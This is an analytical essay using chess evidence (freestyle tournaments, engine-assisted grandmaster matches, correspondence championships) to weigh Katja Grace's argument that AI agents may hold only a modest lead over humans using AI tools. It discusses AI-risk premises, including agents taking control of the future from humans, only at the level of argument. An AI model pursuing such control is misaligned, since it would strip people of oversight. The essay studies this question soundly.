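# What chess shows about AI agents compared with humans who use AI tools

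## What is the argument, and why does chess come into it?

Writers on AI risk distinguish tools, which present options for a person to choose from and act on, from agents, which choose and carry out actions themselves in pursuit of a goal. Most scenarios in which people lose control of advanced AI involve agents. How plausible those scenarios are depends partly on how far an agent would outperform the people competing with it, who will have AI tools of their own. Chess is a natural place to look for evidence about the size of that advantage because it is one of the few activities in which strong humans, strong programs and humans assisted by programs have all competed under the same rules, with clear scores.

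Chess entered this dispute in 2022, when a commenter used it to respond to a point about tools in Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The point was one of the gaps Grace saw in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival.

### Grace's claim

The argument that Grace was criticising has three parts. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be bad by human lights, and such systems could take control of the future from humans. Her point about tools is an objection to the last part, and it goes roughly like this:

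1. "Human-level capability" is a moving target, because people keep acquiring better tools. An AI agent that made art would easily outpace an artist working in 2015, but it might have almost no speed advantage over one working in late 2022, who had image generators.
2. So the right comparison for an advanced agent is a human who has state-of-the-art AI and other tools, rather than an unaided human.
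3. If people continually have access to tool versions of AI capabilities, the human side of the comparison improves as the agents do.
4. It is therefore unclear that agents must ever have an overwhelming lead on important tasks, though Grace adds that they might.

Grace's claim is about the size of the gap between AI agents and humans who use AI tools, and she says she is not arguing that humans might be better than AI systems. If the gap is smaller, she reasons, AI systems face less pressure to accrue power, and any loss of human control comes more slowly. Fairly ordinary measures might then be enough to counter it, such as subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage.

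Other considerations can also outweigh a small gap. Grace's next entry is about trust: employers do not understand AI agents well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. An employer who cares about trustworthiness may well hire a person with tools if an agent is only slightly better, but may accept the risk if the agent is vastly better.

So a counterexample to Grace needs an agent that beats a tool-using human by a wide margin on a task that matters.

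She grants agents three advantages over a human with a tool:

- There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if nobody can train a system with the relevant ability without also producing an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal and can make every step serve it. A tool that handles one part of a larger problem lacks that knowledge.
- The interface is smoother. Someone who can multiply in their head does it more easily, and more often, than someone who has to get out a calculator.

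Grace says only that the missing tool and the shared goal may or may not matter much. She thinks the interface matters mainly for brief, fast, unimportant tasks. Good mental arithmetic helps with rough estimates and cheap groceries, but she guesses that it helps little with large financial choices, because fetching a calculator takes so little time compared with making the decision. She expects the same pattern with AI. Agents would do substantially better at rapid interaction with people and in quickly changing strategic situations, while people using AI tools would do most of the large one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

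The third step of Grace's argument fails if no equivalent tool exists, a possibility that deserves more attention than she gives it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tools will tend to fall behind. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This doesn't show how large any lead would be. Gwern also argues, more damagingly for Grace, that the methods by which a system learns to choose actions also help it choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to use outside resources. If this is right, a system without such methods will be worse at working out the answer, and people will have inferior tools.

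Gwern also treats the human as a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, the firm can never more than double its speed by improving the algorithm. Grace already allows for this case in her account of brief, fast tasks. She disagrees with Gwern mainly about slow, important work, where a person has time to consult the tool properly. Speed matters little there, so Gwern needs a different argument, which is that people who cannot check a machine's choices will introduce more errors than they correct. Gwern gives human-machine chess as one example.

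### The commenter's reply

The commenter doubted that the evidence supported Grace "unless the non-agentic machines are also AI", and gave two reasons, each with an example from chess.

Programmers kept improving chess programs for two decades after a computer first beat the best human player. By the end of that time, the commenter wrote, a human using a program no longer had any advantage over the program alone.

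*AI is better than non-AI.* In 2017, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, "fairly decisively" beat Stockfish, which the commenter described as one of the best non-AI chess programs.

The illustration for the first premise is weaker than the premise itself, because a human who gives no advantage doesn't necessarily make the result worse. For her purposes, Grace also needs to know how much worse the human makes it.

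The second premise depends on reading "non-agentic" as "non-AI". Grace's heading does use the phrase "non-agentic machines", but the text beneath it is about people with state-of-the-art AI tools, so she had already met the condition the commenter wanted to impose. Another reader in the thread objected to calling Stockfish "non-AI", because computer scientists would class it as AI and a student would learn its basic algorithms from an AI textbook. The reader suggested that the commenter might have meant that Stockfish used no machine learning, or that people had written its heuristics by hand. The commenter replied that Stockfish probably counted as AI from version 12, released in late 2020, so the label "non-AI" was fair for a match in 2017.

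The date is a reasonable defence of the label, but the label isn't enough to support the reply. Even if AlphaZero was far stronger than Stockfish, a person could in principle have used AlphaZero as a tool. The match counts against Grace only if the stronger program had to be an agent, and the commenter gave no reason why it did.

The commenter also wrote that if the machines in Grace's comparison have to be AI, her point may not be separate from her earlier argument that AI might turn out non-agentic. This is partly right, because Grace does need capable AI that people can use as a tool. But her earlier argument was that strongly goal-directed systems might be uncommon. Here, such systems could be widespread and still lack an overwhelming lead, as long as tools of similar ability existed alongside them.

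### Engines, tools and agents

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations, scoring positions, or both. Classical engines, such as Stockfish before 2020, score positions with a method that people wrote and tuned, while neural engines, such as AlphaZero, use a neural network that learned how to score them. A human player and the engine or engines helping them form a team, which chess players also call a "centaur".

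The tool/agent distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including the recommended action, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent executes the action. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He listed Rybka, a chess engine, among other software that works in essentially the same way.

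On this definition, whether an engine is a tool or an agent depends on what happens to its output. If it shows its preferred moves to a player who then decides, it is a tool. If it plays the moves itself, it is an agent, at least in this thin sense. (Grace's essay is partly about systems that pursue goals far more broadly than that, and whether AlphaZero or Stockfish resembled those is another matter.)

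Karnofsky thought people should picture very advanced AI as a tool by default too, because practically all existing software could run that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, disagreed. According to the forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he replied that tool AI is nontrivial and not obviously how people should or will develop advanced AI.

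Grace's worry that an agent may have no equivalent tool does not apply to chess, because the same engine can advise a player or play for itself, using the same calculation. An advisory engine also loses little by not being given the final goal, since it already scores positions by their prospects for winning the game. The remaining differences between a person using an engine and an engine playing alone are the interface and whatever the person's own judgement adds or takes away. How much the interface hinders the player varies, because a game can last a few minutes or several months.

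### Two ways to measure a team

"The human helps" can mean two different things, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, keep them apart. Augmentation is the amount by which a team outperforms the human alone. Synergy is the amount by which it outperforms the better of the human alone and the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, write the two as formulas. With P for performance, H for the human, A for the machine and H+A for the team:

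$$\text{augmentation} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\text{synergy} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Augmentation can be large and positive while synergy is negative. This happens whenever the team performs better than a weak human alone but worse than a strong machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern on average across experiments with generative AI on many kinds of task. They estimated augmentation at 0.53 standard deviations and synergy at −0.35.

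Measuring synergy requires results for the human, the machine and the team on the same task. Chess can provide all three, but few researchers have used it for this lately. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies covering 2023 to 2026, and only seven of those groups evaluated synergy.

The usual unit of performance in chess is the Elo rating. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If one player scores a share p of the available points against another, the difference between their ratings is

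$$\text{difference} = 400 \times \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.5, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the players have equal ratings. Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' scores by ten.

| Rating difference | Stronger side's expected points per 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |
| 800 | 99 |

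Suppose a human is rated 2800, an engine 3600, and the two as a team 3550. Augmentation is 3550 − 2800 = 750, and synergy is 3550 − 3600 = −50. In 100 games against the engine, the human alone would score about one point, while the team would score about 43. In this example, the commenter is right that the human makes the team weaker than the engine alone. Grace is also right, because the engine is far stronger than the unaided human but has only a modest lead over the human who uses it.

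The commenter's second premise brings in another machine. Call it B, and suppose that the person's own engine, A, is stronger than the person. B's lead over the team then splits into two parts:

$$P(B) - P(H+A) = [P(B) - P(A)] - \text{synergy}$$

The bracket is the difference between the two machines, and a result like AlphaZero's against Stockfish is evidence about that difference. The claim that "humans subtract" is about the synergy term. If B is 100 points stronger than A in the invented case, its lead over the team is 100 + 50 = 150 points. But if the person gets access to B and uses it as their tool, the bracket drops to zero, and only the synergy between that person and B matters. Grace's argument assumes that people keep getting access to B, or something close to it. How long that takes is a question of fact, and it affects how large a lead an agent can build in the meantime.

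### What would "radically better" mean?

Grace gives no number, and the Elo scale doesn't provide one. It has no zero point that stands for no skill, so "twice as good" has no meaning on it. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only when the players were rated in a common pool of opponents under similar conditions. The difference between a rating on a human list and one on an engine list is therefore not a valid prediction.

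Some rating differences are still easy to classify. At 100 rating points, the weaker side takes more than a third of the game points, which is a clear disadvantage but not an overwhelming one. At 800, it takes one in a hundred, which seems fair to call overwhelming. Reasonable people could disagree about a difference of around 400, where the stronger side scores ten game points for every one it gives up.

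Draws make rating gaps harder to interpret. A player who wins 55 games and loses 45 scores 55 points out of 100, and so does a player who wins 10 and draws 90. The rating formula gives both a lead of about 35 rating points, even though the second player never lost. With two wins and 98 draws, the lead shrinks to about 7. Strong engines make few mistakes, and there may be a draw ceiling, a level of accuracy at which nearly every game is drawn and results no longer show which player is stronger. Grace raises the general question of how much room for improvement a task leaves. Near such a ceiling, a small rating gap between an engine and a team could mean that the human does little harm, or that the human does as much harm as usual but it no longer loses games.

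## Did teams of humans and engines beat engines alone up to 2014?

Teams of humans and engines probably did beat engines alone, but by a small margin, and the evidence is thinner than the teams' reputation suggests. The ideal test would be a long series of games between teams and unaided engines, with the same engines and hardware on both sides. The events up to 2014 fell short of this. In some, both players were humans using engines. In others, teams and unaided engines entered the same tournament, but the reports give placings rather than a count of the games between the two groups. The clearest count comes from a tournament in early 2014.

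### Advanced Chess, 1998

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then launched Advanced Chess, in which both players consult a computer during the game. The first event was his six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, and both programs gave quick access to several engines.

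The Independent reported that the match ended level, with two wins each and two draws, before Kasparov won a five-minute play-off. Polhill (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, noted that neither man had time to use his laptop in the play-off, and thought the play-off games were the only decent chess of the event.

No engine played alone in León, so the match can't show whether a team was stronger than an engine. At most, it suggests that engines narrow the gap between two human players. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, an online timeline, contrasts the 3–3 score with Kasparov's earlier 4–0 win over Topalov and concludes that the computers had cancelled Kasparov's tactical advantage. Ten games are weak evidence for that conclusion. The León event used the format for five years and then returned to ordinary chess, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*.

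### The PAL/CSS tournaments, 2005–2008

In freestyle chess, entrants could use any engines, opening books, hardware and human helpers, or let an engine play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Computer-Schach und Spiele (CSS) ran them on the internet server of the German company ChessBase.

The first of them produced a famous result when two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won as team ZackS. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, roughly the level of club players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists their equipment as three computers and four engines: Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. They came through a qualifying event for untitled players and won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above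 2600 and with computers of his own.

Three grandmasters, who also had engines and human colleagues, reached the last four along with ZackS. Together, these four teams had eliminated every entrant that relied mainly on a computer, including the Hydra machines, which ran a chess program on special multiprocessor hardware. This was a good result for teams, and it did not depend on the two amateurs.

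The second tournament was less favorable to the human partners. About 150 entrants from 37 countries took part, and Zor_champ, a team from the United Arab Emirates that used the Hydra hardware, came first. The engine Rybka came second when partnered with its author, Vasik Rajlich, and third when it played without help under another operator. The comparison is imperfect because Rajlich was the person who knew Rybka best and because Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* does not mention what hardware either copy ran on.

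Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who promoted freestyle events from 2005, also reported that players in the second tournament had 45 minutes each plus 5 seconds a move. For the third, the organisers expected to go back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, so that people could play "a more constructive role" against the unaided engines. The teams' results therefore depended partly on a time limit that the organisers chose with teams in mind. This fits Grace's view that tools help people least when everything happens quickly.

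Nickel (2014) reviewed all eight events in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* and concluded that the results favoured teams overall, despite some spectacular successes for engines. The teams' advantage was clearer in round-robin tournaments, where they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare, than in open tournaments with pairings at short notice. Engines also drew many games, especially with White.

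*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from about 2013, looked at the moves instead of the results. It used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine than any available to the players, to check 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and 849 by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. It ranked them by how often the player chose the move Stockfish rated best, and by how much each move lost on average in Stockfish's evaluation.

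Teams took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100 in the first ranking, but their average error was slightly higher than the engines'. This may be partly because the unaided engines with the lowest errors came mostly from test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, somewhat longer than freestyle players had. Teams may also have found the best move more often but made larger mistakes. Either way, the study supports only a modest advantage for teams in choosing moves.

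### Did a good process beat both strong players and strong machines?

People still repeat the rule that Kasparov drew from ZackS's victory. According to *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, he held that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

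The evidence comparing ZackS with strong humans comes mostly from the final against Dobrov, and a one-point margin over four games is weak evidence. If two equally strong sides draw half their games, each will win a four-game match about 36% of the time. ZackS had already got through the earlier rounds, which makes pure luck less likely, but this was a single tournament. ChessBase's report lists the team's hardware and engines but doesn't describe how the two men used them. Kasparov attributes the result to "better process", but having four engines to compare could also explain some of it.

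There is even less evidence for the comparison with a strong computer. ZackS finished ahead of the Hydra machines, but the report mentions no game between them. The winner of the next tournament had the Hydra hardware, which doesn't suggest that process had made strong machines unimportant.

Kasparov later wrote that human strategic guidance combined with a computer's tactics was "overwhelming". *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes this remark, but its results support a narrower claim. The study compared the same people across three formats: conventional tournaments, tournaments for teams of humans and engines, and engine tournaments, in which people chose and tuned the engines but did not intervene in the games. The sample had 112 players from 39 national federations, with games from 2000 to 2017.

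Their main analysis estimated how a player's ratings affected the chances of winning, drawing or losing. It covered 4,929 conventional games, 905 team games and 122 engine games.

- In conventional chess, a player with a rating about 183 points higher was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win.
- In team games, this effect all but disappeared. The rating of the player's engine made no detectable difference either, although the analysis of engine ratings used only 499 team games.
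- A player's record in earlier team games did matter. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure made a win about 7.6 percentage points more likely.
- Skill with engines was unrelated to ordinary chess skill in team games. In engine games the relationship was, if anything, negative, though the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

So working with engines seems to be a separate skill from playing chess well. This supports the second half of Kasparov's rule much better than a single final does.

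The study doesn't support the first half. Teams played only other teams and engines played only other engines, so it doesn't measure synergy. One team can reliably beat another because its human helps more or does less harm, and the regressions would look the same either way.

### The Freestyle Battle 2014

The Freestyle Battle 2014 had enough teams and engines playing alone to compare the two. Thirty invited entrants played a 29-round round robin on the InfinityChess server from February to April. Each had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, and the prize fund was $20,000. Before every round, an entrant could choose to play as a team, entering each move by hand, or to let an engine play automatically from a prepared opening book. Sixteen entrants always played as teams and nine mostly did. Three mostly let an engine play alone, and two always did.

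Nickel, who directed the tournament, counted the games between teams and engines after 18 rounds. There were 96 of them. Teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which comes to 53.5 points, or a share of 0.557. The rating formula turns this into

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 40 \text{ Elo}$$

This lead is very uncertain. The standard deviation of a single result was about 0.305, so the standard error of the average over 96 games was about 0.031. The 95% interval for the teams' share of the points is therefore 0.496 to 0.618, or roughly −3 to +84 Elo.

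This calculation treats the games as independent, but a small group of people and engines played all of them, so the true interval should be somewhat wider.

Teams also had the white pieces in 54 of the 96 games, which is an advantage because White moves first. Nickel gives the wins for each colour, and the draws are the remaining games.

| Teams' colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Teams' score |
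|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

Weighting the two colours equally lowers the teams' score to 54.4%, a lead of about 31 Elo, with an interval of about −9 to +72.

Nickel noticed that 20 of the teams' 24 wins came with White and inferred that their superiority lay mainly in exploiting an opening advantage. He knew the players and the games, so he may be right, but the split by colour is weak evidence because engines also won mostly with White, in 9 of their 13 victories. Teams scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, while engines scored 56% and 35%. The teams' lead is nine percentage points with either colour, as it must be, because each side's score with White determines the other's score with Black. A small general advantage for teams, added to the usual advantage of moving first, would produce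 similar results.

The results also varied by engine.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Teams won | Drawn | Teams lost | Teams' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic (two versions) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran Cryptic, a private engine, on unusually strong hardware. Teams scored 50% against it. Against the other engines combined, they scored 58%, equivalent to a lead of about 58 Elo. A difference of eight percentage points between groups of 30 and 66 games could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that good enough hardware eliminated the human contribution.

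The tournament ran for another 11 rounds, but the final standings don't settle whether teams beat engines alone. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Intagrand first with 20.5 points from 29 games, ahead of Maximus on 19.5 and Regina_H.Milch on 19. These totals don't separate games against teams from games against engines, or games an entrant played by hand from those left to an engine, so Nickel's 96 games are still the best count.

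Taken at face value, they suggest that teams were slightly ahead, though the two sides may have been level. They are hard to reconcile with engines having a large lead over teams in early 2014, which a counterexample to Grace would have required.

### What else differed between the two sides?

A lead of 30 or 40 points is small enough for almost any difference in equipment to account for it.

**Hardware** is the obvious candidate. Participants in the Freestyle Battle usually ran two PCs, with machines ranging from four cores to about 24. Nickel lists using several computers among a team's possible advantages. But the other side could also have stronger machines, as it did with Cryptic. Nickel thought hardware mattered less than it had a few years before, because ordinary four-core computers now handled many positions without error.

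The unaided engines had help from people as well. An engine playing automatically followed an **opening book** that somebody had prepared, so "engine alone" meant only that nobody intervened during the game. The winning team had a specialist for this work. Ang (2014), in *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, names four members of Intagrand, among them Nelson Hernandez, a leading maker of opening books. An article on the website of the company Optum describes how the team merged millions of engine games with high-level human games in a private database, and adds that its members did not consider themselves accomplished chess players. Preparation is a real human contribution, but a team could do it beforehand and then let an engine play. (The runner-up, Alcala, known online as Maximus, competed by himself.)

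Teams could also consult **several engines**. Of the 21 participants who told the organisers what they used, 18 named Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo. Using more than one could help considerably. In one position from the tournament, Nickel found that Stockfish needed three minutes to find a winning move, while Houdini on the same computer took 80 minutes to show even a slight preference for it. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says the human's job was usually to pick which program to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than to add any chess judgement.

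If so, part of the apparent synergy comes from having three engines instead of one. A fair test would match the team against an automatic system that chose among the same three. This is less of a problem for Grace's view than for Kasparov's, because a person who chooses well among several tools is still a person with tools. But a program might also learn to make that choice.

The last problem is **who chose to enter**. The Freestyle Battle invited experienced freestyle, computer chess and correspondence players, and several of its leaders had won or placed in earlier events. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what an average person would add to an engine. Krakowski and colleagues checked whether strong players had avoided team chess. They found little sign of this in 2005, when the average rating was 2462 in team events and 2487 in conventional ones. The averages diverged in later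 years, but the main findings held when the researchers used only games from 2005 to 2008. Because this check concerns only chess strength, it doesn't show how people who never tried freestyle would have done with an engine.

In the Freestyle Battle, entrants could switch format between rounds, and some who normally played as teams let an engine play alone when they had other obligations. An engine left running for an absent owner may not have had the best preparation or hardware, which would make the teams look better than they were.

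Other differences worked against the teams. Handling several programs takes time. An engine playing alone loses no time this way, and it keeps calculating while its opponent thinks. People also make clerical errors. Molina (2014), who played in the tournament, reviewed its games in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* and listed 15 that he thought had been spoiled by slips, bugs or similar accidents. In one, a player meant to capture a pawn but dropped the queen on the wrong square with the mouse. In another, a mistaken entry allowed checkmate in a position that should have been drawn. Two of the 15 were engine bugs, but most of the rest were mistakes that only a person could make. They illustrate Grace's point about interfaces, because a team may know the right move and still fail to play it.

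Molina does not separate these games into team against team and team against engine, so there is no way to correct Nickel's figures for them.

### Grandmasters with an old engine, summer 2014

A few months later, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson organised two exhibition matches in California to find out whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between an old engine and a new one.

In July, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, an engine from 2008. He put Rybka's rating at about 3050 and Stockfish's at about 3290. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) reports three losses and a draw. His notes show that his own judgement both helped and hurt him. He got the draw by ignoring Rybka's unfavourable evaluations of his opening and steering for a completely blocked position. In the second game, tired and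 with a draw in sight, he quickly played a losing move that Rybka had only briefly ranked first. In the third, he rejected the correct move, which Rybka had recommended, and soon had a lost position.

Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played the latest Stockfish in August 2014 with help from Rybka 3. According to the organisers' announcement, *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23* (Nitro, 2014), Rybka ran on a 2008 MacBook and Stockfish on an eight-core Mac Pro, and each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tables. Klein, in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, reports that Nakamura drew the first game and lost the second after 147 moves, and the game database entry *Nakamura / Rybka* has the same results. In the second game, he relied on Rybka's analysis and opened up a position that he had apparently closed, and then lost.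 Accounts of the match sometimes give the score as 3–1 to Stockfish, but this includes two further games in which Nakamura had no engine and started a pawn ahead.

The grandmasters scored one point in the six assisted games. An engine rated 240 points below its opponent should score about 20%, or 1.2 points out of six. With a gap of 200, the figure Klein gives, it should score about 1.4. The difference in hardware would have lowered both estimates. So the two grandmasters did about as well as Rybka might have done without them, although six games are far too few to tell whether the grandmasters helped or hurt.

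These results are compatible with those of the Freestyle Battle, where the teams had current engines. Nakamura and Naroditsky used a weaker machine (A in the earlier terms) against a stronger one (B), and the gap between the machines was several times larger than any contribution seen from a human partner that spring. Nakamura, one of the world's best players, scored half a point from two games with an engine that was six years out of date. For Grace, access to recent tools therefore matters more than the skill of the person using them.

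## Does a human still add anything to today's engines?

A human probably adds very little to today's engines, and nobody seems to have measured whether the contribution is a small gain or a small loss. In early 2014, teams of humans and engines led unaided engines by about 30 or 40 Elo, with a wide margin of error. Engines have since become so accurate that most games between well-equipped sides end in draws, whether or not a person takes part. These results make it unlikely that people do much harm when they have plenty of time, but are almost no help in detecting smaller effects.

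### The Ultimate Challenge, 2017

InfinityChess, the server that hosted the Freestyle Battle 2014, ran a larger tournament in 2017, also with a $20,000 prize fund. More than 60 entrants took part, and they could again play as teams or let an engine play alone. The most detailed figures are in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a participant, Ozymandias, who calculated performance ratings during the event.

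In his last table, Zor and Soloman, both listed as engines playing alone, shared the highest score, 11½ points from 20 games. The organisers expected Zor to keep the lead on tie-break if anyone matched its score, but these were interim standings and don't show who won.

Zor had three wins, 17 draws and no losses. Ozymandias thought luck explained much of this, because Zor had met two opponents rated more than 200 points below it. Up to move 26, the second opponent followed a losing line that had appeared four rounds earlier.

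In the table, the 17 entrants who had played at least 15 games as teams had a median performance rating of 2498, and the 49 who had let an engine play alone in at least 15 games had a median of 2494. The entrants chose their own format, engines and hardware, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows no sign of the lead that teams seemed to have three years before.

There are other reasons for caution. Ozymandias found eight games in which the database recorded the wrong playing mode. He also counted some games as draws when a slip in an unclear position had decided them, and justified this by the draw rate, which he put at 89%.

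### Recent correspondence championships

In correspondence chess, a game lasts months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines. In its world championship finals, each player has 50 days for every ten moves. If haste and awkward interfaces hold human-engine teams back, those teams should do best in correspondence chess.

ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* gives the results of the 2015–18 event. *32nd iccf wc statistics* has the counts for 2020–22. Tani (2025) and Tani (2026), both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, cover the two latest finals.

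| Final | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games | Source of the decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29th, 2015–18 | 136 | 123 | 13 | The champion won three; eight players won at least one |
| 32nd, 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 17 | One player lost 13 |
| 33rd, 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 10 | A player's death |
| 34th, from December 2024 (as of August 2026) | about 57 of 105 | all | 0 | – |

Ten players shared the title in the 33rd final. Each received a win against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died in December 2023, and drew all their other games. The 34th final began with 15 players instead of the usual 17 because the organisers couldn't find enough qualified players who wanted to take part.

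Decisive games were more common in earlier finals. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows that Marjan Šemrl took the 24th title by winning six of his 16 games. CCLA, an American correspondence league, dates that final to 2009–2012. Dronov needed three wins in the 29th final. ICCF's *World Championship 30 Final* shows that Andrey Kochemasov needed two in the next. Players could still win on the board in the 31st final. In a game published by ICCF, Ron Langeveld, one of three joint champions, beat Stanislav Marek in 40 moves.

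Wins are also rare below world championship level. A player in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game, and another participant noted that the loser had dropped a piece in an equal position. When the 33rd final had produced 55 draws and no wins, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, found this unsurprising with "17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing". Another member of that forum guessed that the only win might come from somebody copying an engine's move wrongly.

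### Did Edwards win any game by play?

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. Some critics say he won neither game through better play, and his own notes, which Tomas reproduces in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, support this.

Edwards's first win came when an opponent entered the wrong move and lost a piece at once. His second came when Steffen Bock of Germany, who had drawn three games, resigned his other 13 for reasons Edwards never learned. A player in the American forum thread ran two of Bock's lost games through Stockfish and found the final positions even.

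That leaves three decisive games in the final, and Edwards describes each of them:

- Thomas Schwetlick allowed a checkmate in an otherwise even position.
- One Portuguese player resigned to another on the day of Bock's resignations. Edwards believed he had done so deliberately, to help a compatriot.
- Sergey Osipov beat Schwetlick, who had chosen a dubious opening.

So only the last of the 17 decisive games looks like a win by superior play, and the loser's choice of opening explains much of that result. Edwards wrote that he had wanted another win to give the title more legitimacy.

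This makes his title poor evidence that human planning wins games against current engines. He may still have contributed by finding good plans that opponents with engines were able to resist.

### What players think they contribute

Edwards had very powerful computers, but he denied that hardware had decided the championship. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says engines are superb at tactics and at judging positions but weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. He says his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were human ideas that he checked by computer.

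A person could plausibly help an engine find long-term plans. An engine can examine continuations only to a limited depth, often called its horizon. If a plan's benefit appears only beyond that depth, the engine may score the plan's first move no higher than a move that does nothing. A person who suspects that a certain arrangement of pieces would win can set it up, have the engine assess it, and then look for a way to reach it.

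*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), which Edwards wrote after taking the title, gives two examples from his earlier wins. In one, against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the engines of the time recommended that White castle, which kept an extra pawn but led to an ending that Black could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards played a rook move instead and won the resulting ending. In the other, against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, he had prepared a bishop move that, at low search depth, appeared to lose a piece. Its strength became clear only after a sacrifice four moves later.

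Both ideas depended on telling the engine where to look. This is a real skill, and there are so many possible continuations that good directions could save an enormous amount of computing. But Edwards chose the examples himself, and he didn't run the same engine on the same positions for equally long without his guidance.

Edwards's main example from the championship is a 119-move game against Osipov. He wanted to make Black advance a pawn that shielded the queenside. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so Edwards had to rearrange his pieces within that limit, and he did it in 38 moves. His engines gave White a small, steady advantage and rated every reasonable move about the same. Edwards says no computer would have considered the sequence, though he repeatedly used one to test the arrangements he was aiming for.

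He carried out this step of the plan, but the game was still a draw. In his later article he concludes that the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Tomas hoped the analysis would hold up, but pointed out that Stockfish 15 quickly refutes many analyses that earlier players had spent dozens of hours on with older engines. The game shows that a person can have a plan that an engine doesn't display, but since it was drawn, it doesn't show whether the plan was better than the engine's moves.

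Edwards is also less optimistic in that article than his supporters sometimes are. He writes that neural engines changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring in fixed structures may be the main hope left to people. Hal Terrie, a chess master in the American forum thread, suggests this is because neural engines have learned from millions of games which kinds of move tend to succeed in the long run, so they can favour a sacrifice whose benefits lie too deep for them to calculate. If he is right, the engines have learned part of what people like Edwards used to contribute.

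### Could hardware or another program replace the person?

The correspondence results don't establish that a player would do better to spend the same effort on computing power. Critics of the human contribution often argue this, and they may be right. Uski believed that Tansel Turgut, one of the ten joint champions in the 33rd final, was using a machine with 256 processor threads. Turgut drew every game except the one against Dronov. If Uski was right, the machine gave Turgut no more visible advantage than careful human planning gave anyone else.

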